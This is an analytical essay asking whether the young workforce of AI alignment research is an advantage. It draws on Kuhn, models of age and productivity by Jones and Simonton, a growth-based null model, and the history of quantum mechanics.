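# Age and scientific discovery: what the evidence says about a young AI alignment field

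## The argument from young scientists to a young alignment field

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. It is part of a wider field usually called AI safety. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote an influential essay in 1993 on the coming of machines more intelligent than people, but organised work on the dangers began only around 2000, and several of the people who began it were students or held no academic post. Much of the field's growth since then has happened outside universities. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, describes a community in which young researchers train, find funding and publish their own work in step with new model releases. They work this way partly because they are in a hurry. Jacob Hilton,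 a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, says in the article that people who expect a takeoff in AI within two years may feel they have no time to stand around writing.

Whether such a young workforce suits alignment research affects practical decisions. Funders have to choose between a gifted undergraduate and a professor who wants to change subject, and the professor has to decide whether to switch. Some people in the field think its youth is an asset, citing the history of science, while others think the field mainly lacks experience.

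### The case for youth

The argument for youth runs as follows:

1. Alignment has no paradigm, that is, no settled framework of shared problems, methods and model solutions.
2. In fields without a paradigm, young researchers do best.
3. So a young workforce is an advantage for alignment.

The favourite historical support is quantum mechanics, which physicists in their twenties did much to build.

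*Intellectual diversity in AI safety*, a post on an effective altruism forum, is a typical statement of the claim that alignment has no paradigm. It describes AI safety as "a pre-paradigmatic science", much newer than biology or physics and less grounded in testable facts. Progress on the basics often comes when someone writes a blog post about a way AI could go and readers who find it persuasive incorporate it into their understanding of the problem. The post concedes that in most sciences people who discard their predecessors' work wholesale are cranks, but argues that a fresh start is still worth trying in AI safety. This is an argument for fresh thinking, which can come from a person of any age. An argument for youth also needs the claim that young people do best in such fields.

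That claim came up in an online exchange among people who work on AI safety. One participant asked why "a bunch of kids/students" had founded the field after Vinge's essay, rather than someone with credentials and standing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, had read Vinge as a teenager, at first wanted to speed up AI development, and turned to safety around 2000. The philosopher Nick Bostrom became interested as a doctoral student but did not set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until 2005. Vinge was a professor of computer science and, as far as the participant knew, never got involved.

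A second participant was not surprised, and replied that young people and outsiders usually pioneer new fields because existing paradigms have shaped older people more and older people have more to lose. The participant argued that these two handicaps outweigh older people's expertise and resources.

The first participant doubted the word "usually", because the founders of cryptography, the theory of computation, algorithmic information theory, decision theory and game theory all seemed to have been much more established. But Alan Turing was a young mathematician when he described his machines in 1936, and Gregory Chaitin was young when he became one of the inventors of algorithmic information theory. The participant also conceded that narrow, mathematical fields might differ from AI safety. Both sides reasoned from cases that came to mind rather than from a count, and such cases are often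 memorable because the discoverer was so young.

The sceptical participant made a point that deserves more attention than the lists. Founding a new field and creating a new paradigm inside an existing one may have different causes. Alignment is about twenty-five years old, so whatever explains who founded it may not explain who will do the best work in it now.

Another exchange concerned the age at which researchers are worth funding. One writer favoured people who start as teenagers. A critic replied that intellectual productivity in subjects like mathematics and physics peaks between the mid-twenties and mid-thirties, then lowered that range after looking up some names more or less at random: Newton's calculus at 24, Einstein's 1905 papers at 26, Hamilton's mechanics at 28 and Cantor's set theory at 29. By that estimate, a 25-year-old is well within the peak and an 18-year-old is usually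 too young.

The first writer replied that Einstein began studying physics at 17 or 18, and might never have discovered anything if he had started at 26. An 18-year-old cannot enrol in a school of AI safety but can, with funding, start learning alone. The writer would not expect that funding to produce results in less than four years. The critic agreed about starting early, but would usually advise beginners to study general mathematics and computer science, with AI safety on the side, because those subjects contain far more high-quality knowledge than AI safety does.

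By the end the two hardly disagreed, since the critic had been talking about age and the other writer about years of preparation. Four famous examples couldn't have settled the question anyway, because they leave out everyone else who was working on physics at 26.

### The case for experience

The opposing argument has a similar shape:

1. Good alignment research requires technical depth and research taste, the ability to judge which questions and approaches are worth pursuing.
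2. People acquire both slowly, and mostly by working beside someone who already has them.
3. A young workforce has less of both, and too few senior people to pass them on.
4. So a young workforce is a handicap for alignment.

This worry is old. An early critic of the Singularity Institute, the organisation through which Yudkowsky worked, asked why a body with such an ambitious and dangerous goal would draw on an amateur online community instead of recruiting at Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American defence research agency. More recently, someone who had hosted about eight retreats for around 60 people in 2022 and 2023 reported having a fair idea of how well at least half of the guests understood the core concepts of alignment. Only two met the host's standard. The host thought many of the rest put their hopes in approaches that those concepts would have shown to be doomed. This is one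 person's private assessment, and the host did not report anyone's age. At most, it suggests that people had not learned the field's existing ideas, which can happen just as easily to older people.

The case for youth starts from the field's lack of a paradigm, but that lack can also support the case for experience. In a mature science, a beginner can learn judgment from textbooks, which set out the standard problems and show what a solution looks like. Without such textbooks, a newcomer has to get that judgment elsewhere, most likely from an experienced colleague. Transformer raises a related worry that AI safety researchers, by building their own institutions, may have solved academia's problems but created new ones.

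The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, but the evidence for both could be true. Young researchers might produce most of the rare ideas that reorganise a field while also producing, on average, weaker papers and more false starts. If so, whether youth is an advantage for alignment depends on whether the field currently needs such ideas more than it needs reliable work.

### What Kuhn said about the young and the new

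Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, is the source of both the word "paradigm" in this debate and the best-known statement that the young remake sciences. His claim is narrower than the version people usually repeat.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for what guides normal science, his term for the ordinary work of a mature science. According to the encyclopedia article *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm gives scientists puzzles to solve and the tools for solving them. Students learn it largely through worked applications, which they accept on the authority of their teachers and textbooks.

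A preparadigmatic field has not yet acquired its first paradigm. Its researchers disagree about problems and methods as well as answers. *Maturing Scientific Communities*, a summary of Kuhn's early chapters, describes rival schools that each look for the facts they consider relevant, guided by the paradigms they find most influential from other areas of thought. This rivalry typically lasts until one school wins.

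A scientific revolution happens later in a science's development. Kuhn defined it as an episode in which a community replaces an older paradigm, in whole or in part, with "an incompatible new one". It usually follows a crisis, a period when persistent anomalies make researchers unsure of the old rules.

In his discussion of crises, Thomas Kuhn wrote that the people who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change". He thought that such people are less committed by prior practice to the traditional rules, so they are more likely to notice that those rules no longer work and to think of another set.

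Kuhn's remark is about people who change a paradigm, so using it to support a young alignment field leaves a gap. If alignment is literally preparadigmatic, it falls outside the cases Kuhn was describing, because it has no paradigm to change yet and no traditional rules for older researchers to cling to.

A defender of youth could repair this argument in two ways. The first is to cite Kuhn, who thought research in a crisis was much like research before the first paradigm because the rules are loose in both, although disagreement in a crisis is smaller and better defined. The second is to argue that older entrants to a preparadigmatic field bring habits from their earlier work. A machine learning professor's habits might blind the professor to new ideas in alignment, as loyalty to an old paradigm would. I find the second repair more promising, but it makes the obstacle a long career in a neighbouring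 subject, and a 24-year-old fresh from a machine learning degree has some of those habits too.

Kuhn also wrote "or very new", so a middle-aged scientist from another discipline fits his description as well as a graduate student does. Someone new to a field could still know its problems well. In the same passage, Kuhn described the new paradigm as arriving in the mind of someone "deeply immersed in crisis".

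In a footnote, Kuhn called the generalisation about youth so common as to be a cliché, but said that lists of great theoretical contributions gave it only impressionistic support and that it needed systematic investigation. The psychologist Harvey Lehman had published extensive data on age and achievement in 1953, but Kuhn pointed out that Lehman had not separated contributions that reconceive a field from the rest, or asked what circumstances go with late productivity.

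### Three meanings of age

Much of the confusion comes from using "young" to mean three different things. Chronological age is years since birth. Career age is years since a researcher's first publication or doctorate. Time in field is years since the researcher started working in a particular field.

A 45-year-old physicist who finished her doctorate at 28 and is in her first year of alignment work has a career age of 17 and a time in field of less than one year. A 26-year-old colleague who began alignment research at 19 and published his first paper at 22 has a career age of four and a time in field of seven years. He is younger but has much more experience in alignment. Both could fit Kuhn's description of the inventors of a new paradigm, since he is young and she is new to the field.

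The arguments above concern different kinds of age, though this isn't always explicit. If quickness of mind peaks early, the relevant age is chronological. The suggestion that older people have more to lose is mostly about career age, since people accumulate reputations and posts over a career. Technical depth can also come with career age, and the physicist may have plenty of it. But she doesn't know which alignment ideas people have already tried, and she can learn that only by spending time in the field.

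The date someone entered the field also complicates the argument from age. In the forum post *Prometheus's Shortform*, Prometheus regretted not moving into alignment research a year sooner, because the field went mainstream in 2023 and everything became harder. Being a year younger would not have helped, since the field would have been just as crowded. Some people in the field also hold that its best thinkers are still disproportionately those who were around very early. Even if that is right, it could support the case for either youth or experience, because those people were mostly young when they started and have now been in the field longest. They also joined before the subject was respectable, which may select for unusual independence at any age.

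### What would count as evidence

Whether alignment lacks a paradigm depends on how far its researchers agree on the central problems, the examples used to train newcomers and the results that count as solutions. The answer may well be a matter of degree. The participant who credited the young with founding new fields also thought that "ML safety", which approaches the problem through experiments on machine learning systems, already amounts to half a paradigm.

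Testing the claim that the young do best in such fields requires counting major discoveries by age group and knowing each group's share of active researchers. If researchers under 35 make 60 per cent of a field's major discoveries but are only 40 per cent of its researchers, they are making one and a half times their share. If they are 60 per cent of its researchers, age has made no difference, and if they are 75 per cent, their older colleagues are doing better. The last case is plausible because a fast-growing new field fills up with young people. Ideally, a study would also compare fields with and without a paradigm, and specify which of the three ages it measures. Prize records and citation data mostly come from established sciences, so there is probably little evidence on the fields that matter most here.

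Even clear evidence that young people make the great discoveries would not show that a field with more young people, or fewer old ones, would make more such discoveries, because the young may depend on older colleagues for training, criticism and money. Natural experiments test this more directly than lists of discoverers. When a death or a political dismissal removes senior scientists for reasons unrelated to their research, one can see whether the people left behind do better or worse. The case for experience needs the same kind of evidence about mentors, records of how the quality of research changes over a career, and reports from the people who hire and supervise alignment researchers about what their recruits cannot yet do.

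## Theories of why age might matter, and why it might only seem to

If young researchers do make more than their share of discoveries, the reason matters, because most of the proposed explanations apply only to certain fields or kinds of researcher. Youth may also have no effect, and only appear to have one because a fast-growing field is full of newcomers.

The most familiar explanation is that minds slow down with age. According to a survey of the debate on the blog Nintil, fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, starts to fall in people's thirties. Researchers dispute the exact age, partly because later generations score better than earlier ones, so studies that test people of different ages in the same year make the decline look earlier than it is. Studies that follow the same people for decades make it look later, because people get better at the tests. *The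 combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Murgia, 2016) cites work that puts any significant loss of the abilities researchers need at around 80, when most of them have retired.

Whichever date is right, mental slowing would handicap older people in every science, though perhaps more in mathematics than in history. So it is not a special reason to want young people in a field without a paradigm.

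### Attachment to old ideas

Attachment could be that reason. Older scientists are more used to the existing ideas and have more to lose, so they may be slow to invent replacements or to accept other people's. The best-known version of this theory is Max Planck's claim that new theories win because their opponents die. Long before Planck, the chemist Antoine Lavoisier wrote, in a passage that Nintil quotes, that the human mind "gets creased into a way of seeing things". He put his hopes in the young, and also in mathematicians and physicists who came to chemistry with a fresh mind, without saying that they had to be young.

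Attachment is partly habit. Experienced scientists often solve a problem by recognising that it resembles earlier ones, which is fast and usually works. But a really new possibility resembles nothing they have seen, so it looks implausible to them, while a beginner who has to reason from first principles may see that it could work.

The psychologist Dean Simonton doubts that more preparation always helps, despite the common rule that world-class work in any field takes about ten years of it. In *Creative Development as Acquired Expertise* (2000), he compared the success of 911 operas by 59 classical composers and found that it did not simply rise with the composer's experience. He suggested that too much specialisation can hurt and that work in neighbouring genres can help. Opera is very different from science, but he also named Freud, Pavlov, Piaget and Skinner as innovators in psychology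 who trained at the margins of the field.

The rest of scientists' attachment to their theories is self-interest. A scientist whose standing rests on a theory loses something when it is overturned. This is a weaker reason to expect age to matter than it seems, because young scientists have interests too. They need jobs, and a university may well prefer someone with more publications and a productive research programme to a recent graduate with an untried one. An established scientist has less to lose by failing. John Goodenough, who did his Nobel-winning work on lithium-ion batteries when he was over 50, was still leading his laboratory at 98 and pursuing a battery design so speculative that, according to Nintil, it might violate the laws of thermodynamics.

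Habit and self-interest both grow with the time someone has spent on particular ideas, so attachment is mainly a theory about time in a field rather than age. Newcomers are not always young. Among applicants for a standard research grant from the US National Institutes of Health, 15.7 per cent of those classed as new investigators were over 55.

If attachment to existing ideas is the cause, long-standing members of a field should lag when a new idea contradicts what they know, and otherwise do as well as anyone. Older newcomers should do about as well as young ones, unless they bring strong habits from a neighbouring subject. In a field with no settled framework, people become attached to the ideas of their own school. A 28-year-old who has defended one approach to alignment for six years may therefore be more attached than an older physicist who joined the field last spring.

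### The burden of knowledge

Researchers usually need existing knowledge, though so far it has appeared mostly as an obstacle. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts from the observation that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. Suppose a researcher has to understand A, B and C to work on D. Once someone has solved D, the next generation must also learn D before working on what follows. Researchers can respond by studying longer, which delays their first contribution. They can also learn a narrower part of the field and rely on colleagues for the rest.

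Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, expresses this as E = bD, where E is the time spent in training, b is the breadth of a researcher's expertise and D is the distance to the frontier. If researchers train for longer and still end up with narrower expertise, then D, which equals E/b, must have risen. Longer training alone would not show that the frontier had moved, since people might train for longer to build up a reputation before applying for grants.

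Jones found roughly this pattern in American patent records for 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years a decade. Each decade, inventors who worked alone became about 6 per cent less likely to change technical field between patents. Jones could find birth dates for only 7.5 per cent of US inventors, who were not a random sample, but he did not need birth dates to measure the trends in teamwork and specialisation.

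An extra year of training makes every later year of research more productive but costs a year of research now. In Jones's model, a researcher who wants to maximise lifetime output stops training when

f′(E) × ∫g(a)da = f(E) × g(E),

with the integral running from E to the end of the career. The function f(E) is the productivity that comes from E years of training, and g(a) is everything else that affects output at age a, such as natural ability and health. The left side is the gain from a little more training, spread over the remaining career. The right side is the output that the researcher gives up today. If natural ability is greatest in youth, longer training is doubly expensive because it uses up the best years.

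Jones found that inventors had their first patent at about the same age in most fields. The average was 29 in 31 of 36 technical categories, including nuclear technology and furniture. He had expected, roughly, that people would start younger in fields with less to learn. He counted only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which limits how far the averages could differ, but he reports the same result for other age ranges.

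He attributes this to crowding. A field with little to learn attracts more people, who duplicate one another's work until the field is no more rewarding than one with more to learn. People then do about the same amount of training in every field, but specialise more in fields with more to learn. If this held for alignment, the field's short reading list would attract more people but wouldn't make its contributors any younger. However, the model describes an economy in steady growth, where people have already spread across fields, and a new field may not have reached that point. Alignment also may not be quick to learn, because someone who runs experiments on AI systems needs to know a good deal of machine learning as well as the alignment literature.

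Jones suggests that the burden can also fall, because a scientific revolution may simplify a field and leave the next generation with less to learn. He links the youth of the physicists who built quantum mechanics to such a change. A revolution may also help the young by making established knowledge "a hindrance rather than a help", as Scientific American suggests in a report on his work with Bruce Weinberg.

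If old knowledge has merely lost its value, experienced researchers lose their head start but can learn the new material alongside everyone else. If it misleads them, they fall behind, and the explanation is again attachment. Comparing experienced researchers with newcomers of the same age during the upheaval would help distinguish the two.

### Codification

The sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton proposed that how long it takes to reach a field's frontier depends on how well its knowledge is organised. In a highly codified field, a compact, connected theory covers many findings. A physics student who learns a few equations can derive much of what earlier physicists had to establish case by case, and so reaches open problems early. In a less codified field, the student has to learn many separate findings and judge which ones matter, which takes experience. On this theory, the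 young should do best in subjects like physics and mathematics.

On Zuckerman and Merton's account, experience should count most in a preparadigmatic field like alignment, because it has no agreed body of theory to condense. This weakens the usual argument for youth in alignment, which takes its examples from physics, one of the most codified sciences, and applies them to a field near the other extreme. A defender of youth could reply that a field with few findings is quick to learn, even if they are badly organised. That may be true of the ideas specific to alignment, but it is less plausible for the judgment needed to choose among them.

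Some evidence also counts against codification as a fixed difference between sciences. *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) found that the relation between age and Nobel-winning work varied substantially more over time than across fields. If physics suited the young simply because of its subject matter, the differences between fields should be larger and more stable. The theory is more plausible if codification can change within a field, since a new theory can make the field more orderly and later findings can make it less so. The paper also found that the ages followed changes in how much of the prize-winning work was theoretical, which fits this version of the theory.

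Fields also differ in how quickly their knowledge goes out of date. Abramo and colleagues cite older studies in which output fell more steeply with age in physics, chemistry and biology than in mathematics and economics. Mathematics is highly codified, so obsolescence probably explains this contrast better than codification does. More recent studies find smaller differences between disciplines.

### Simonton's model of a career

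Simonton also developed a model centered on how many ideas a researcher has left. Simonton (1991) assumes that people start their careers with different amounts of creative potential, defined as the total number of contributions a person could make in an unlimited life. The researcher first turns this potential into ideas (ideation) and then develops the ideas into finished products (elaboration).

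Let m be the initial potential. If the researcher turns the remaining potential into ideas at a constant rate a, the potential left after t years is me^(-at). Ideas enter a stock of unfinished work, and the researcher completes that stock at rate b. Solving for the yearly output p(t) gives

p(t) = c(e^(-at) - e^(-bt)), where c = abm/(b - a).

Output starts at zero, since no idea is finished yet. It rises while the stock of unfinished work builds up, and falls as the supply of new ideas runs down. The peak comes when the slope is zero, that is, when ae^(-at) = be^(-bt). Dividing and taking logarithms gives

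t = ln(b/a)/(b - a).

The values usually quoted for a typical career are a = 0.04 and b = 0.05, which put the peak at ln(1.25)/0.01, or about 22 years. Output is already 78 per cent of its peak in year 10 and still 81 per cent in year 40. UC Davis' *Piqued About Your Creative Peak in Life* reports that Simonton found older people produce at about half their peak rate, but faster than in their first decade. The usual values agree with this, since they put output in year 60 at 50 per cent of the peak and average output over the first ten years at 45 per cent. Other pairs of values could fit too, so this shows only that the usual ones are reasonable.

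The model measures time by career age, so a person who starts at 25 peaks at about 47, and one who starts at 40 peaks at about 62. Suppose the 45-year-old physicist described earlier, who has a career age of 17 and has just moved into alignment, began with the same potential as her 26-year-old colleague, who has a career age of four. She is then at 97 per cent of her peak, and he is at 41 per cent of his. But this assumes that her career age carried over when she changed fields. If the move resets it to zero, she is at only 12 per cent after a year. The equation can't be used to determine which assumption is right, and the difference matters a great deal for a field that recruits from other subjects.

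The model describes how much people produce, so it needs a further assumption to cover great discoveries. Simonton holds that the proportion of a creator's works that succeed fluctuates randomly over a career and does not improve with practice. Successes should then be most common when output is highest. This is a prediction about averages, so an early masterpiece does not contradict it.

Abramo and colleagues describe the model as a contest between a shrinking supply of innovative ideas and growing experience. But both rates in the equation are constant, so the modeled researcher doesn't improve with experience, and output rises early on only because work takes time to finish. Abramo and colleagues also report the objection that the model ignores motivation. Some economists think that output falls because researchers near retirement have less to gain from further work. Several studies have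 found that output rises before a promotion and falls after it, which is hard to explain by a steadily shrinking supply of ideas.

The rates also differ between fields, and historians and philosophers peak late. Doubling both rates would halve the time to the peak, to about 11 years. Without estimates of a and b for alignment, we cannot use the model to predict whether alignment researchers should peak at 35 or 50.

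### What growth alone would produce

Suppose all these theories are wrong and everyone in a field, whatever their age, has the same chance of making a discovery in any given year. Under this null model, a growing field still produces many young discoverers.

Let the number of people entering the field each year grow at a constant rate g, and let everyone stay for L years. People who entered u years ago belong to a smaller intake than today's, by a factor of e^(-gu). Adding up the intakes of the last x years and dividing by all the intakes still active gives the share of the field with x years or less in it:

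(1 - e^(-gx))/(1 - e^(-gL)).

If careers last 35 years and a field grows by 2 per cent a year, about 19 per cent of its researchers have been in it for five years or less. At 25 per cent growth, the share is about 71 per cent. If everyone is equally likely to make a discovery, these newcomers also make about 71 per cent of the discoveries. Even if their more experienced colleagues were twice as productive, newcomers would still make 55 per cent. A list of discoverers from such a field would seem to show that inexperience is an advantage, even though newcomers were half as productive.

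The result changes little if researchers do not all stay for exactly 35 years. In a proof about the growth of a research workforce, Jones assumes that researchers leave at random at a constant rate. With an average career of 35 years, that assumption gives 22 and 75 per cent instead of 19 and 71.

The formula counts newcomers, who are young only if the field recruits young people. If everyone enters at 25 and leaves at 60, the share under 40 is 51 per cent when the field grows at 2 per cent and 98 per cent when it grows at 25 per cent. A field that grew just as fast by recruiting only professors in their fifties would have many newcomers but no young discoverers.

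Jones gives a general rule for correcting for these shares: an age group's share of discoveries is proportional to its share of the workforce multiplied by its average potential for making them. With two groups, dividing one by the other gives

output per head of the young relative to the old = (young share of discoveries ÷ old share of discoveries) ÷ (young share of workforce ÷ old share of workforce).

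As an invented example, suppose that researchers under 40 make 78 per cent of a field's discoveries. If they are 70 per cent of the workforce, they make about 1.5 times as many discoveries per person as older researchers. If they are 80 per cent, they make about 0.9 times as many. The table combines this calculation with the growth formula, again assuming that people enter at 25 and leave at 60.

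| Yearly growth | In the field five years or less | Under 40 | Output per head of under-40s relative to elders, if they make 78% of discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19% | 51% | 3.3 |
| 7% | 32% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 41% | 80% | 0.9 |
| 25% | 71% | 98% | 0.08 |

The difference between 7 and 10 per cent growth is enough to reverse the conclusion.

The choice of whom to count may matter little in an established workforce. Jones tried the ages of the whole American population, of all workers, and of scientists and engineers, and got similar results. The ageing population accounted for about 40 per cent of the twentieth-century rise in the age at which Americans made great discoveries and inventions, and a change in when people were productive accounted for the rest. The choice would matter more in alignment, where it is less clear who counts as a researcher. Including every student on a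 short training programme would raise young people's share of the workforce and lower the estimate of their output per head.

Some illusions remain even after correctly accounting for the ages of the workforce. Simonton (1988) discusses two that arise even when the record of discoveries is accurate. The compositional fallacy is to treat a group's total output at each age as if it described one person's career. Some people die or leave the field early, so the total falls at later ages even if those who remain are as productive as ever. Differential competition arises because a growing field has more researchers each year. If a history book has room for ten discoveries per decade, a researcher's work at 55 competes with more work for a place than their work at 30 did. Growth can therefore make careers seem to decline.

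Another problem is that comparing people of different ages in a single year also means comparing different generations. Abramo and colleagues note that universities now select young academics more strictly than they once did, which could make older ones look worse for reasons unrelated to ageing. But the youngest group also includes many people who will soon give up research, which makes the young look worse. Following the same people through their careers avoids comparing generations, but the field changes as they age.

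## Historical cases: quantum mechanics, the Manhattan Project and the founders of new sciences

Besides quantum mechanics, people who write about age and discovery often cite the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, and usually claim that its scientists were 29 on average. More cases come from Kuhn's list of works that, in his view, gave a field its paradigm. Most of the ages in these cases are documented, and they don't always match the popular accounts.

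### Who built quantum mechanics

Between 1900 and 1924, physicists explained a growing number of facts about light and atoms by adding quantum rules to classical mechanics. Historians call the result the old quantum theory. Between 1925 and 1927, physicists replaced it with quantum mechanics, the theory still in use. The table lists the main contributions to both theories, with the physicists' ages calculated from their birth dates.

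| Date | Person | Age | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Max Planck | 42 | Energy quanta, to explain heat radiation |
| 1905 | Albert Einstein | 26 | Light quanta |
| 1913 | Niels Bohr | 27 | Atom with permitted orbits and quantum jumps |
| 1915–16 | Arnold Sommerfeld | 47 | Elliptical orbits and further quantum numbers |
| 1916 | Albert Einstein | 37 | Probabilities for quantum jumps |
| 1923 | Louis de Broglie | 31 | Waves associated with matter |
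| 1924 | Hendrik Kramers | 29 | Quantum theory of how atoms scatter light |
| Dec 1924 | Wolfgang Pauli | 24 | Exclusion principle |
| Jul 1925 | Werner Heisenberg | 23 | First paper of the new mechanics |
| Sep 1925 | Max Born | 42 | Matrix mechanics, with Jordan |
| Sep 1925 | Pascual Jordan | 22 | Matrix mechanics, with Born |
| Nov 1925 | Paul Dirac | 23 | Independent version of the new mechanics |
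| Jan 1926 | Wolfgang Pauli | 25 | Hydrogen atom by matrix mechanics |
| Jan 1926 | Erwin Schrödinger | 38 | Wave mechanics |
| Mid-1926 | Max Born | 43 | Probability interpretation of the wave function |
| Mar 1927 | Werner Heisenberg | 25 | Uncertainty principle |
| Sep 1927 | Niels Bohr | 41 | Complementarity |

Nine of these 17 contributions came from people under 30. A different choice of rows would change the count, but any fair list would include several people in their late thirties and forties. Young people dominated most clearly between July 1925 and January 1926, when the six people in the table who contributed to the new mechanics had a median age of 24. Their mean age was 29, because Born and Schrödinger were much older than the rest.

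Whose age matters most depends partly on how quantum mechanics should be interpreted, which physicists have not settled. Schrödinger, who was 38, developed wave mechanics, while Heisenberg (23), Born (42) and Jordan (22) developed matrix mechanics. The two turned out to be mathematically equivalent. But as Heilbron and Rovelli (2023) point out in *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized*, wave mechanics is the central novelty in interpretations that treat the quantum state as real, and matrix mechanics is the central novelty in those that play the state down.

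According to a UBC Chemistry abstract for a talk by the historian Alexei Kojevnikov, more than 200 publications on quantum mechanics appeared within 18 months of Heisenberg's first paper on it, and "untenured" scientists under 30 wrote most of them. This is better evidence than a list of famous physicists because it covers ordinary papers too. However, the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine's *Alexei Kojevnikov*, a page about his research, describes the community itself as about two hundred postdoctoral and graduate students, most of them young. Young scientists may therefore have written no more than their share of the papers. Checking this would require the ages of everyone working on quantum theory in 1925.

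### From Heisenberg's paper to matrix mechanics

In 1925, the old quantum theory still could not accurately model the spectrum of anything heavier than ionised helium, according to the American Institute of Physics. In this theory, an electron circles the nucleus in one of a series of permitted orbits, numbered n, and the atom gives off light when the electron jumps from one orbit to another. Bohr's correspondence principle connected the theory to classical physics. For large n, the frequency of the light from a jump of τ steps, ν(n, n−τ), approaches τ times the frequency at which the electron circles. The principle also related the brightness of the light to the size of the matching component of the electron's motion.

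In July 1925, Heisenberg stopped using electron orbits and kept only the quantities connected with the light that atoms emit. Classical physics describes an orbit as a sum of simple vibrations, each with its own amplitude. Heisenberg replaced these amplitudes with a new set, x(n, m), one for each pair of the atom's states, so the electron's position became a table of numbers instead of a path.

To put such tables into the equations of motion, he had to know how to multiply them. The frequencies of successive jumps add up, so a jump from n to k followed by one from k to m gives

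ν(n, k) + ν(k, m) = ν(n, m).

The entry for x² that belongs to the pair n and m must vibrate at ν(n, m). Heisenberg obtained it by adding up the products for every intermediate state k:

x²(n, m) = Σₖ x(n, k) x(k, m).

The order matters when we apply this rule to two different tables. Let A have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B have the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). Then AB has a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, while BA has its 1 in the bottom right corner.

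Heisenberg didn't know what to make of this. According to *Quantization is a mystery* (2012), he gave the manuscript to Born, his professor in Göttingen, and left for Leiden and Cambridge. Heisenberg ended it by inviting a deeper mathematical study of methods he had used "rather superficially". Born soon recognised the rule as matrix multiplication, which he had learned as a student in Breslau about twenty years earlier. He first asked Pauli to help work out the theory. Pauli, then 25, refused because he thought heavy mathematics would spoil Heisenberg's physical ideas. Born then turned to Jordan, who was 22.

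Born and Jordan wrote the electron's position as a matrix q and its momentum as a matrix p. The old theory had a rule for selecting the permitted orbits, and Heisenberg had already turned it into a condition on the amplitudes. In matrix form, as *From Heisenberg and Schrödinger to the P vs. NP Problem* (2025) explains, this condition fixes the diagonal entries of pq − qp. Each of them equals h/2πi, where h is Planck's constant and i is the square root of −1. Born guessed that all the other entries were zero, and Jordan found a proof. The equations of motion imply that pq − qp stays constant in time, but an entry off the diagonal would vibrate at the frequency of its jump, so it must vanish. The result is

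pq − qp = (h/2πi)1,

where 1 is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For ordinary numbers the left side would be zero, so this equation contains the whole difference between the new mechanics and the old.

Matrix mechanics kept the classical equations of motion but replaced ordinary variables with matrices. Born and Jordan considered only systems with one degree of freedom, such as a particle moving along a line. *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016) says they left the general case to a further paper, which they wrote with Heisenberg. Going by the page numbers in *Understanding Heisenberg's 'Magical' Paper of July 1925*, Heisenberg's paper was 15 pages long, Born and Jordan's was 31, and the joint paper was 59. Within months, Pauli had used the theory to calculate the spectrum of hydrogen.

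Dirac developed his own version of quantum mechanics in Cambridge from Heisenberg's paper. He saw at once that the equations of classical mechanics were not "in any way at fault" (quoted in *Between classical and quantum*), and that physicists only had to change the mathematical operations they performed with them.

Heisenberg was 23 when he found the central idea, and Born was 42 when he supplied the mathematics that turned it into a theory. Born's older knowledge helped because Heisenberg had reinvented part of a subject that Born had studied in his youth. Heisenberg won the Nobel Prize for 1932, while Born won only in 1954, for the probability interpretation. Heilbron and Rovelli note that Born's citation left out his work on matrices altogether. Anyone who infers the age of discoverers from prizes will therefore count Heisenberg at 23 for matrix mechanics but miss Born at 42.

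Some writers go further and deny Heisenberg credit for the central idea too. *Space-Time in Quantum Theory* (2020) argues that his paper merely reinterpreted one that Born and Jordan had finished a month earlier, which already contained "quantum vectors" identical to the later matrix elements. Heilbron and Rovelli confirm that the earlier paper called for a theory of observable quantities. But even *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927*, which credits Born and Jordan with the final breakthrough, attributes the multiplication rule, on which the rest depended, to Heisenberg.

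### What the older physicists and their schools supplied

Physics Today's *demythologizing quantum history* traces the popular story of Heisenberg as a lone genius to Heisenberg himself, and describes the development of quantum mechanics as collaborative from the start. Much of the collaboration took place through three institutes led by older men: Sommerfeld's in Munich, Born's in Göttingen and Bohr's in Copenhagen. Eckert (2001) identifies these as the leading centres for quantum theory. *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics* (Joas, 2025) reports that the three professors exchanged young students from the early 1920s. These students had unusually good teachers, though contemporaries called the resulting work *Knabenphysik*, or boys' physics.

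In Munich, students learned the most detailed version of the old quantum theory and how to apply it to spectra. Sommerfeld taught both Pauli and Heisenberg there, and his textbook brought the postwar generation up to date. Göttingen was stronger in mathematics. Born had adapted methods for calculating the orbits of planets to electrons in atoms, and he coined the term "quantum mechanics" before Heisenberg wrote his paper.

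Copenhagen had Bohr, the correspondence principle and money for visitors. According to Kojevnikov's account in the programme of iCHSTM (2013), a congress of historians of science, Bohr's institute took in postdoctoral visitors from abroad, while most German schools of research trained doctoral students. Inflation had ruined the junior lecturers' posts on which young German academics depended, so a stay in Copenhagen was attractive. The visitors brought skills that helped resolve the difficulties in Bohr's programme. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science notes that Denmark's neutrality in the First World War gave the country an unusual opportunity in international science.

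Heisenberg moved between Göttingen and Copenhagen, and his paper combined what he had learned in both. In their work on the scattering of light, he and Kramers had used Bohr's principle to replace orbits with quantities belonging to pairs of states. Heilbron and Rovelli conclude that this collaboration gave him the techniques he needed in July 1925. He was young, but he had been working on quantum theory for almost five years.

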